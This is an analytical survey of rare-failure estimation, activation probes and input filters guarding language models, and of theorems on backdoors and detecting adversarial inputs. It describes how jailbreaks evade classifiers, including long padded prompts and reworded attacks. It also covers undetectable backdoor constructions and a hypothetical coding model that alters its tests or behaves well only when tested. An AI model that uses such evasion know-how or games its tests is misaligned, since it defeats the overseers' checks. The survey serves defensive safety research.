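The last explanation happens to be a proof, but the earlier ones are only estimates. Someone who stopped at the OR gate would expect the circuit to output FALSE on 64 of the 256 inputs, but it never does. This estimate was too pessimistic because it missed some of the circuit's structure, and an estimate that missed a hidden trigger for bad behaviour would be too optimistic.

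### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this approach into a problem with measurable answers. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular output on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They study rare outputs because a widely used model will process far more inputs than it saw in training, and because attackers can make rare inputs common.

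"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. To get reliable answers for comparison, it ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each kind. It selected tokens that the model ranked as the most likely next token on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 texts. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,500 times.

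Ordinary sampling gives almost no information about probabilities this low. An output with a probability of one in a billion would appear in about one in 15,000 tests of this size. In the rest, the tester would estimate its probability as zero, the same as for an output that never occurs.

Importance sampling gets around this by choosing inputs that are more likely to produce the output, then correcting for having done so. Suppose a failure happens whenever a certain token appears, and the token has a one in a million chance of appearing. A tester could include the token in half of the samples and count each failure as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of a failure. Half the samples fail, so the average is 0.000001, which is correct. In general, if *p(x)* is the real probability of an input and *q(x)* is the probability under the tester's choice,

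estimate = average of *p(x)*/*q(x)* over all samples, counting 0 when the output doesn't occur.

Wu and Hilton chose *q* in two ways. One method uses gradients to find which tokens tend to raise the target's score and makes those tokens more common, treating each position separately. The other, adapted from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, takes a random walk through complete texts, changing one token at a time and favouring texts that give the target a high score. Both methods return zero unless they find at least one input that produces the output.

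Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input. In the main version, Wu and Hilton recorded the model's activations just before the final step for 65,536 random texts. They split each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. They combined every first part with every second part, which gave 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the target. This works if the two parts are independent, but Wu and Hilton only made them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

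The table shows each method's average error, measured as *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where *p* is now the true probability of the output and *q* is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The best constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling.

| Layers | Constant guess | Bell curve | Recombined activations | Importance sampling, separate tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
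|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, and recombining activations came next. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombining method many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting it.

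They remain interested in activations because the probability of some outputs is easy to estimate even when an input that produces them is practically impossible to find. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly search for an input that gives a chosen result, but treating the hash's output as random gives a good estimate of that result's probability, 1 in 2^256.

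The scores also overstate every method's accuracy. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers before scoring them, because an estimate of zero would have an infinite error. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those answers in practice. They repeated the tests on the same models without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations gave estimates that were too high.

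Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that breaks one rare event into several more common ones. If an output requires passing six thresholds in turn, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the output's probability is one in a million. Their program starts with a population of activations and discards those furthest from producing the target output. It then copies the rest, moves the copies at random without letting them fall back below the threshold, and repeats these steps until the activations produce the target. The method counts activations as typical if they fit a simple distribution estimated from the model. That distribution didn't always match the real activations, which caused some large underestimates.

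When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat recombining activations in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. Recombining did better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were usually overestimates. An operator worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer it, although neither method guarantees an upper limit.

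All these tests concern a single output token and random texts with independent tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that an operator could easily filter out a single bad token and that the behaviour people worry about usually takes many steps.

### Estimates from the weights alone

ARC then set a more general target. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the problem of estimating how often a model's outputs would trigger a detector for catastrophic outputs. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector fires with probability 10^−18. A tester could estimate this with about three million samples by estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results, whereas observing one catastrophe would take about 10^18 samples.

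The estimate in this example assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore wants such estimates to account for the network's structure.

Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every type of network has a "mechanistic" method that estimates average outputs at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method may use an explanation of the particular network, which can be about as long as the network and make no sense to a person.

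ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the method can't assume unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose everything known about a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic method would adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs until it had a structural reason to expect the same elsewhere. This caution matters if a model might have learned to behave well whenever someone is testing it.

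The clearest success is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for simple networks of fully connected layers with random weights. The program estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. For each layer, it summarizes how the activations vary across inputs, using their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers, called cumulants, that measure departures from a bell curve. It then uses the weights to compute the next layer's summary.

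For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, they proved that this takes less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows with the network's width. The proof assumes simpler activation functions than the ReLUs used in their experiments. In networks 256 neurons wide, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the program's running time was less favourable.

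The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error under 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call trained networks a key open challenge. Trained weights are harder to summarise than random ones because training creates structure that an estimate has to take into account. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC has also matched sampling on some purely mathematical problems, including random logic puzzles. ARC is running a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

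### A trained network with 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how far trained networks are from this standard. ARC has focused mostly on recurrent networks trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest one it describes has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. For numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁, it chooses between the positions by checking whether

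*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

is positive or negative, where the *a*s are positive constants that depend on the region the pair falls in. When the two numbers are close together, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network's dividing line is therefore tilted very slightly away from the line where the numbers are equal, and it gets a pair wrong only if the pair falls in the thin wedge between the two. On random inputs, this predicts about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

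This explanation estimates the failure rate and also identifies the misprocessed inputs. A filter that rejected every pair in the wedge would be sound, but running it would mean doing the network's task, as with the largest-number networks.

The next model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and thinks it more or less understands the model.

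A third model, with 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and has an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Some of them compute the largest number so far with one position left out, which is a sensible way to do the task because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest. ARC built a network by hand on this principle that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained model's other neurons have many more connections, and ARC could not turn what it knew into an accuracy estimate as good as one from sampling. It says that doing so for most of the larger models in the collection would be a major research breakthrough.

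Later in 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, described ARC's agenda for learned structure as full of half-baked thoughts. ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and the researcher wrote that continued failure to do so would be a serious warning sign. ARC had also spent little time on real data, such as the prompts people send to a chatbot. It plans to record structure as it forms during training, partly because someone could disguise the finished weights so that nobody can analyse them.

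### When the usual explanation doesn't apply

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of ARC's programme closest to a filter. The idea is to find an explanation for a model's good behaviour on ordinary inputs, then flag any input on which the model appears to behave well for some other reason.

For example, suppose a coding model gets high marks because its programs pass a set of tests. Normally they pass because the code is correct, but on one input the model writes code that alters the tests. The marks are just as high, but correct code no longer explains them, so a detector would flag the input. This would be more selective than flagging every unfamiliar pattern of neuron activity.

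Nobody has built a detector like this on ARC's principles. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has even stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Its author can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the project is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well. He gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

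### What an estimate is worth to a filter

An operator could use a reliable failure rate to decide whether to release a model. At one failure per billion prompts, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would average about one failure a day. But like any average, the rate would not show which prompts to reject, and it would not hold for prompts that an attacker chooses.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. In principle this covers attacks too. But if all 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens were equally likely, one bad prompt would add 10^−470 to the failure rate. Ruling out such a prompt would require distinguishing 10^−470 from zero, and the tests on language models only went down to probabilities of 10^−9.

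Importance sampling produces examples of bad inputs, which an operator could block or use for further training. Blocking them stops only the attacks already found. ARC expects the main benefit to come from training. If engineers can adjust a model to lower its estimated failure rate, they might make it safer on inputs that nobody has found.

An anomaly detector could filter out individual inputs. To be sound, it would have to flag every misprocessed input, and whether it did would depend on what the explanation covers. The bracket counter uses the same averaging rule for long lists as for short ones, so an explanation of how it computes its answers would fit both, and the detector would miss the mistakes on long lists. It would catch them only if the explanation also covered why the rule gives correct answers, including that it stops doing so when lists get too long.

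## Input filters that read a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on examples to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the activations they produce in a model. The kind of anomaly detector ARC wants would need an explanation of why the model behaves well, but engineers can train a probe without one and without knowing what the activations mean. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to screen requests to their commercial models, so probes are probably the closest that reading a network's internals has come to everyday input sanitisation.

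### From labelled examples to a filter

To build the simplest kind, a linear probe, engineers go through five steps:

1. They collect inputs and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. They run the model on every input and record its activations *h*.
3. They fit a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *s* = *w* · *h* + *b* tends to be high for harmful inputs and low for harmless ones.
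4. They choose a threshold for the score.
5. They decide what happens to an input above the threshold. The system might refuse it, stop an answer halfway, or ask a slower and more accurate classifier.

For the fitting, a training program turns each score into a probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)), with *e* ≈ 2.718,

and adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. Suppose the activations are just two numbers, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −1. An input with activations (2, 1) scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so *p* is 0.88. An input with activations (1, 1) scores 0, so *p* is 0.5. If the threshold for *p* is 0.8, the filter flags only the first.

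A real model produces activations for every token, so each text gets a long list of scores. The simplest probes average them.

The labels serve as the specification. Anthropic's labels came from a larger classifier, so its probe can learn that classifier's errors.

### False alarms, misses and cost

A false positive is a harmless input that the filter flags, and a miss is a harmful one that it accepts. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. A sound filter would have no misses.

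False positives are a serious problem because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 90 of them and flags 0.05% of the others. It flags about 500 harmless requests, so about 85% of its flags are false alarms.

Engineers have to decide how to trade missed attacks against false positives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) sets the threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. It weights false positives on ordinary requests at 50, misses at 5, and false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions, which are hard to distinguish from attacks, at 2. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses. That may be sensible for a service where attacks are very rare, but it gives misses far less weight than a requirement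 of no misses would.

The main advantage of probes is that they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only addition is the sum in step 3. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. Using a separate language model with 4 billion parameters as the filter takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

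### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that screened prompts and answers. The company trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers still got past them by disguising requests or answers so that neither looked harmful alone.

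Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the expensive one. In the final version, a linear probe does this first check:

- The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange, including while the model is writing its answer.
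- If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
- The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to block the exchange.

The classifier's score can outweigh the probe's. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the combined score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, which points towards harmless. But the classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't escalate, so the probe's threshold for escalating has to be low. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, roughly 110 times as much as the whole system flagged.

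Training the probe was awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token, and a harmful answer may start with several harmless sentences. To handle this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each average *s* in proportion to *e*ˢ during training. A stretch of text with an average of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with an average of −2. As a result, the harmless opening of a harmful exchange hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily.

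The researchers tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, although it raised more false alarms on harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Their scores on the attacks were less closely related than those of two separate language models, which suggests that the probe detects something the classifier misses.

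The table compares the four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073 |
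| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The saving in cost is large and clear. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's announcement reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems also had lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system records its verdicts without acting on them. That figure includes every flagged exchange, including any real attacks, so the rate of false alarms may be lower.

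The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is weaker than the table suggests. If the final system were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.75 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would turn up 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be 12%. These figures assume the attempts were independent, and Anthropic changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between campaigns. I think "about as robust, with far less compute" fits the data better than "more robust".

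A universal jailbreak is a single attack that gets such detailed answers to all eight questions. No red-teamer found one for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme for the two-stage system without a probe found none either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic has since used the same design against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which the underlying model tried to write working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model may have done a good deal of work before the flag. The attempts also came from a capability benchmark, whose requests are not disguised.

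By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described the same two stages. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic accepts that the filter will block some harmless work, and calls jailbreaking the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

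### Gemini probes on unfamiliar inputs

Kramár and colleagues studied a filter that reads only the user's input. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were trained on short prompts and conversations, then tested on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. The most extreme were prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, made by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of computer code.

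The linear probe that averages its scores missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 300 tokens, each scoring 10, and that every other token scores −1. The average is

(300 × 10 − 899,700 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.996,

almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Using the highest score instead of the average finds the harmful passage, but a long prompt has many more chances to score high by accident. If that happens to one harmless token in a million, about 59% of harmless prompts this long will contain at least one such token.

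As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that calculates a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with three other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked whether each prompt was an attack. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. "Reworded" attacks are ones that another model rewrote to hide their purpose.

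| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Multi-turn attacks missed (%) | Reworded attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, highest score | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Chosen probe | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
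| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The new design largely solves the problem of long prompts, even though it wasn't trained on any. It helps much less with reworded attacks and still misses more than two in five of them. The probe that misses the fewest attacks would be useless in practice because it flags 44% of harmless long prompts.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also reduced the share of long attacks it missed, to 1.3%, but was 22 times as expensive. This approach also requires engineers to anticipate which unfamiliar inputs the probe will receive.

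Like those at Anthropic, the researchers got better results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies prompts with clearly high or low scores, and the language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since drawn on these findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini.

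### Does it help to know the features?

A detector could replace a probe's unlabeled direction with features from a sparse autoencoder, which people can at least try to label. This might work better on unfamiliar inputs, since a feature that really means "request for malware" should respond however someone words the request.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

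Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found little benefit. SAEs occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve performance. SAEs also seemed promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods later achieved similar results. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods and were repeatedly misled by apparent gains that disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

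Some evidence does favour SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites earlier studies in which SAE features helped researchers remove bias from classifiers and find undesirable features in a model trained to judge answers. In a third study, switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined one example in detail, and some compared SAEs with stronger alternatives than others did. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

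The disappointing results may arise because a detector built on SAE features uses only the features' strengths, whereas a linear probe uses all of the activations, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The features may also be the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Recovering features from real activations may be easier or harder, but a linear probe can use a direction even if no SAE has found it.

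So far, I see little evidence that understanding a model's features makes a detector more accurate. One of the best probes for Gemini came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs, and by the end of the search some of the best programs had comments about hard-to-understand ideas such as "Holographic Attention". AlphaEvolve's probe worked about as well as the one the researchers designed themselves.

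Understanding the probe itself was more useful. The researchers' design for long prompts follows from knowing how averaging affects a short passage, which doesn't require interpreting any features. Knowing the features might still help engineers discover what a probe has learned. For example, if security experts wrote most of the harmful training prompts, a probe might partly be detecting their writing style. A good label for the probe's direction would reveal this, but so might a test on harmless prompts by the same experts. Kramár and colleagues' cybersecurity questions are roughly such a test.

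### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a filter catches every one of *n* harmful test inputs. If its true miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three thousand tests without a miss therefore put the upper limit on the miss rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence, as in the earlier addition example. But if the true rate is at that limit, the same equation gives a 95% chance of at least one miss in the next 3,000 harmful inputs.

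Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system without finding a universal jailbreak, so the rule gives a success rate below about one in 66,000. But the attempts weren't independent, because red-teamers spend hours refining an idea. The one high-risk attack on this system took 30 hours to find. The 198,000 attempts may represent far fewer separate ideas, so the limit should be higher.

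The rule also assumes that future inputs resemble the tests. The averaging probe for Gemini missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, even though nobody had designed the attacks for that particular probe. Tests on short attacks alone could have measured the 14% very precisely without revealing that the probe missed nearly all long ones.

An attacker makes this worse by looking for inputs the tests missed, and can reuse or share any prompt that works. In adaptive tests, attackers adjust their inputs to the specific defence. Such attacks have defeated defences that read activations, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the attacks' success.

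A worst-case guarantee would require a proof that every harmful prompt scores above the threshold. The probe's formula is simple enough to analyse, but the proof would also need a definition of "harmful" and a way to follow every prompt through all the layers before the probe. Researchers have certified some activation monitors, but only for inputs close to known examples. Theorems also limit what any filter can achieve.

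Such a proof would still not cover the software around the filter. Cunningham and colleagues found during red-teaming that bugs in their infrastructure could work as jailbreaks, and they warn that even a perfect classifier is useless if engineers connect it incorrectly.

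## Limits on any filter, and guarantees from system design

Better training data might fix a probe that misses an attack, but several theorems set limits on every filter of a certain kind, however engineers train it. The theorems rest on different assumptions, some of which no longer hold when the filter can read the network's internals.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as withstanding them

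*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting altered pictures is not much easier than classifying them correctly, at least with unlimited computing time. This holds even though a filter only has to detect that a picture was altered, not identify what it shows.

He defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject its input. The detector is robust on a picture *x* at distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within *ε* of *x*. Anyone who has such a detector can turn it into a classifier that never needs to reject and is robust at distance *ε*/2. Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by up to *ε*/2, giving *x*′. The classifier then takes two steps:

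1. It runs the detector on *x*′ and uses the label if the detector accepts.
2. If the detector rejects *x*′, it searches all pictures within *ε*/2 of *x*′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

The search always finds something, because the detector accepts the original *x*, which lies within *ε*/2 of *x*′. Whatever it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* away from *x*, and within that distance the detector never accepts a picture with the wrong label. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If we send every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can notice up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

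The search makes the classifier slow. For a small colour photograph and *ε* = 8/255, it may have to check 9^3072 pictures, or about 10^2,931. But the construction requires no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. He therefore argues that a claim to detect attacks at one distance should surprise us about as much as a claim to classify correctly at half that distance.

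He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One paper's figures amounted to 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another paper allowed changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Detectors with proofs show no such gap. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, close to the 39% that a certified classifier reached at half that distance, 4/255.

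This theorem covers every detector that is a function of the input, including one that reads activations, since the network computes those from the input. Interpretability researchers who built a robust detector would therefore also have made a breakthrough in robust classification. The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible, since people seem to manage robust classification.

The proof needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two inputs is never greater than the distance through a third. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for stickers on a picture, the number of adjoining pixels they cover, doesn't satisfy this. Jailbreaks have no agreed starting input or limit on how far it may be changed, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a filter can catch them.

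### Backdoors that an auditor can't find

An attacker who trains the network has more power than one who only alters its inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

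Their broadest result covers any classifier, but it assumes the bank can only run the model, not look inside it. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. If one-way functions exist (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

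Access to the weights helps here. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures. An engineer who recognised it still couldn't produce a valid signature, and so couldn't name a single bad input. But checking a signature requires no secret, so the engineer could run the same check on every input and reject any that pass. This would be a sound filter against this backdoor.

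The result for a bank that has all the weights is much narrower. It covers two kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which the weights feeding that layer are random and stay fixed during training. The company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with these random weights, in a way that makes the network indistinguishable from an honest one to any efficient program that has the weights and the training data, unless the program can also solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Interpretability tools are efficient programs, so they would not detect the tampering either. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) stresses that this holds for very specific training methods and not for deep learning in general.

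Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with many layers. Their backdoor works the opposite way from most attacks, because it lets its owner change an input a great deal while the output hardly moves. Someone could use it to make a dangerous item look like a harmless one. The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses the input.
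- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Honest and tampered networks of this kind are so similar statistically that no program can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. The owner can find pairs of different inputs that the network treats almost identically. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find pairs anywhere near as close.

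Such pairs also exist in networks of this kind where nobody has planted anything, and again no efficient program can find them. Someone could therefore know every weight, and know that the network confuses certain inputs, without being able to identify any of those inputs. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, because their first layer is trained.

### Judging one suspicious input

A filter has an advantage over an auditor because it can examine the suspicious input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a study from ARC, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked whether this advantage is enough. They describe a game in which an attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and then changes the function so that it is wrong on the trigger. The attacker may change the function's answers on only a small share *ε* of inputs. The defender, who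 can read the whole function, receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with its trigger, and has to say which.

One defence is to predict the correct answer for a suspicious input from the function's answers on other inputs. Its accuracy depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, a standard measure of the class's flexibility. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker has changed at most one answer in a million. The defender takes 9,999 random inputs with the function's answers and uses a known learning method to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The method is wrong at most 100/10,000 = 1% of the time, and the chance that the sample includes any changed answer is also at most about 1%. If the prediction disagrees with the function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

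Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, detection is reliable only when *ε* is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension. Large networks have such a high VC dimension that the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

When a defender has limited computing power, whether they can detect triggers depends on the class of functions. If a program can learn the class efficiently, a defender can also detect triggers efficiently. For the class of all circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic tools exist. One of these tools is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but reveals very little about how it works. Full access to the internals doesn't help the defender, because the attacker has scrambled them.

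Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more encouraging case. When all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues have a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree from examples. So reading a function's structure can make detection faster, at least for functions this simple.

### Washing your hands

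Someone might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash off germs without seeing them. The comparison appears in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which credits it to Or Zamir.

Their example is a program that adds and subtracts on a clock but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose the clock has 100 hours and we want 37 + 85. We pick a random number, say 50, and ask the program for 37 + 50 = 87 and 85 − 50 = 35. Then we ask for 87 + 35, which is 122, or 22 on the clock. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted only 37 + 85 would gain almost nothing, because we rarely ask the program for that sum.

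This simple version works only if the errors are scattered. An attacker who corrupted every pair that adds up to 22, just 1% of all pairs, would spoil the last step every time. Goldwasser and colleagues' methods for linear functions avoid this problem by querying the model only on inputs that each look like an ordinary random input on their own. Since the model is accurate on most such inputs, the attacker can't corrupt many of the answers. They have similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

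These guarantees hold no matter how maliciously someone built the model, and they require no access to its internals. But they do require some knowledge about the right answers, for example that the answers are close to a linear function of the input. Someone screening prompts for harm has no comparable knowledge, because no known formula relates the harmfulness of one prompt to that of a few random ones.

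### A filter that thinks less than the model

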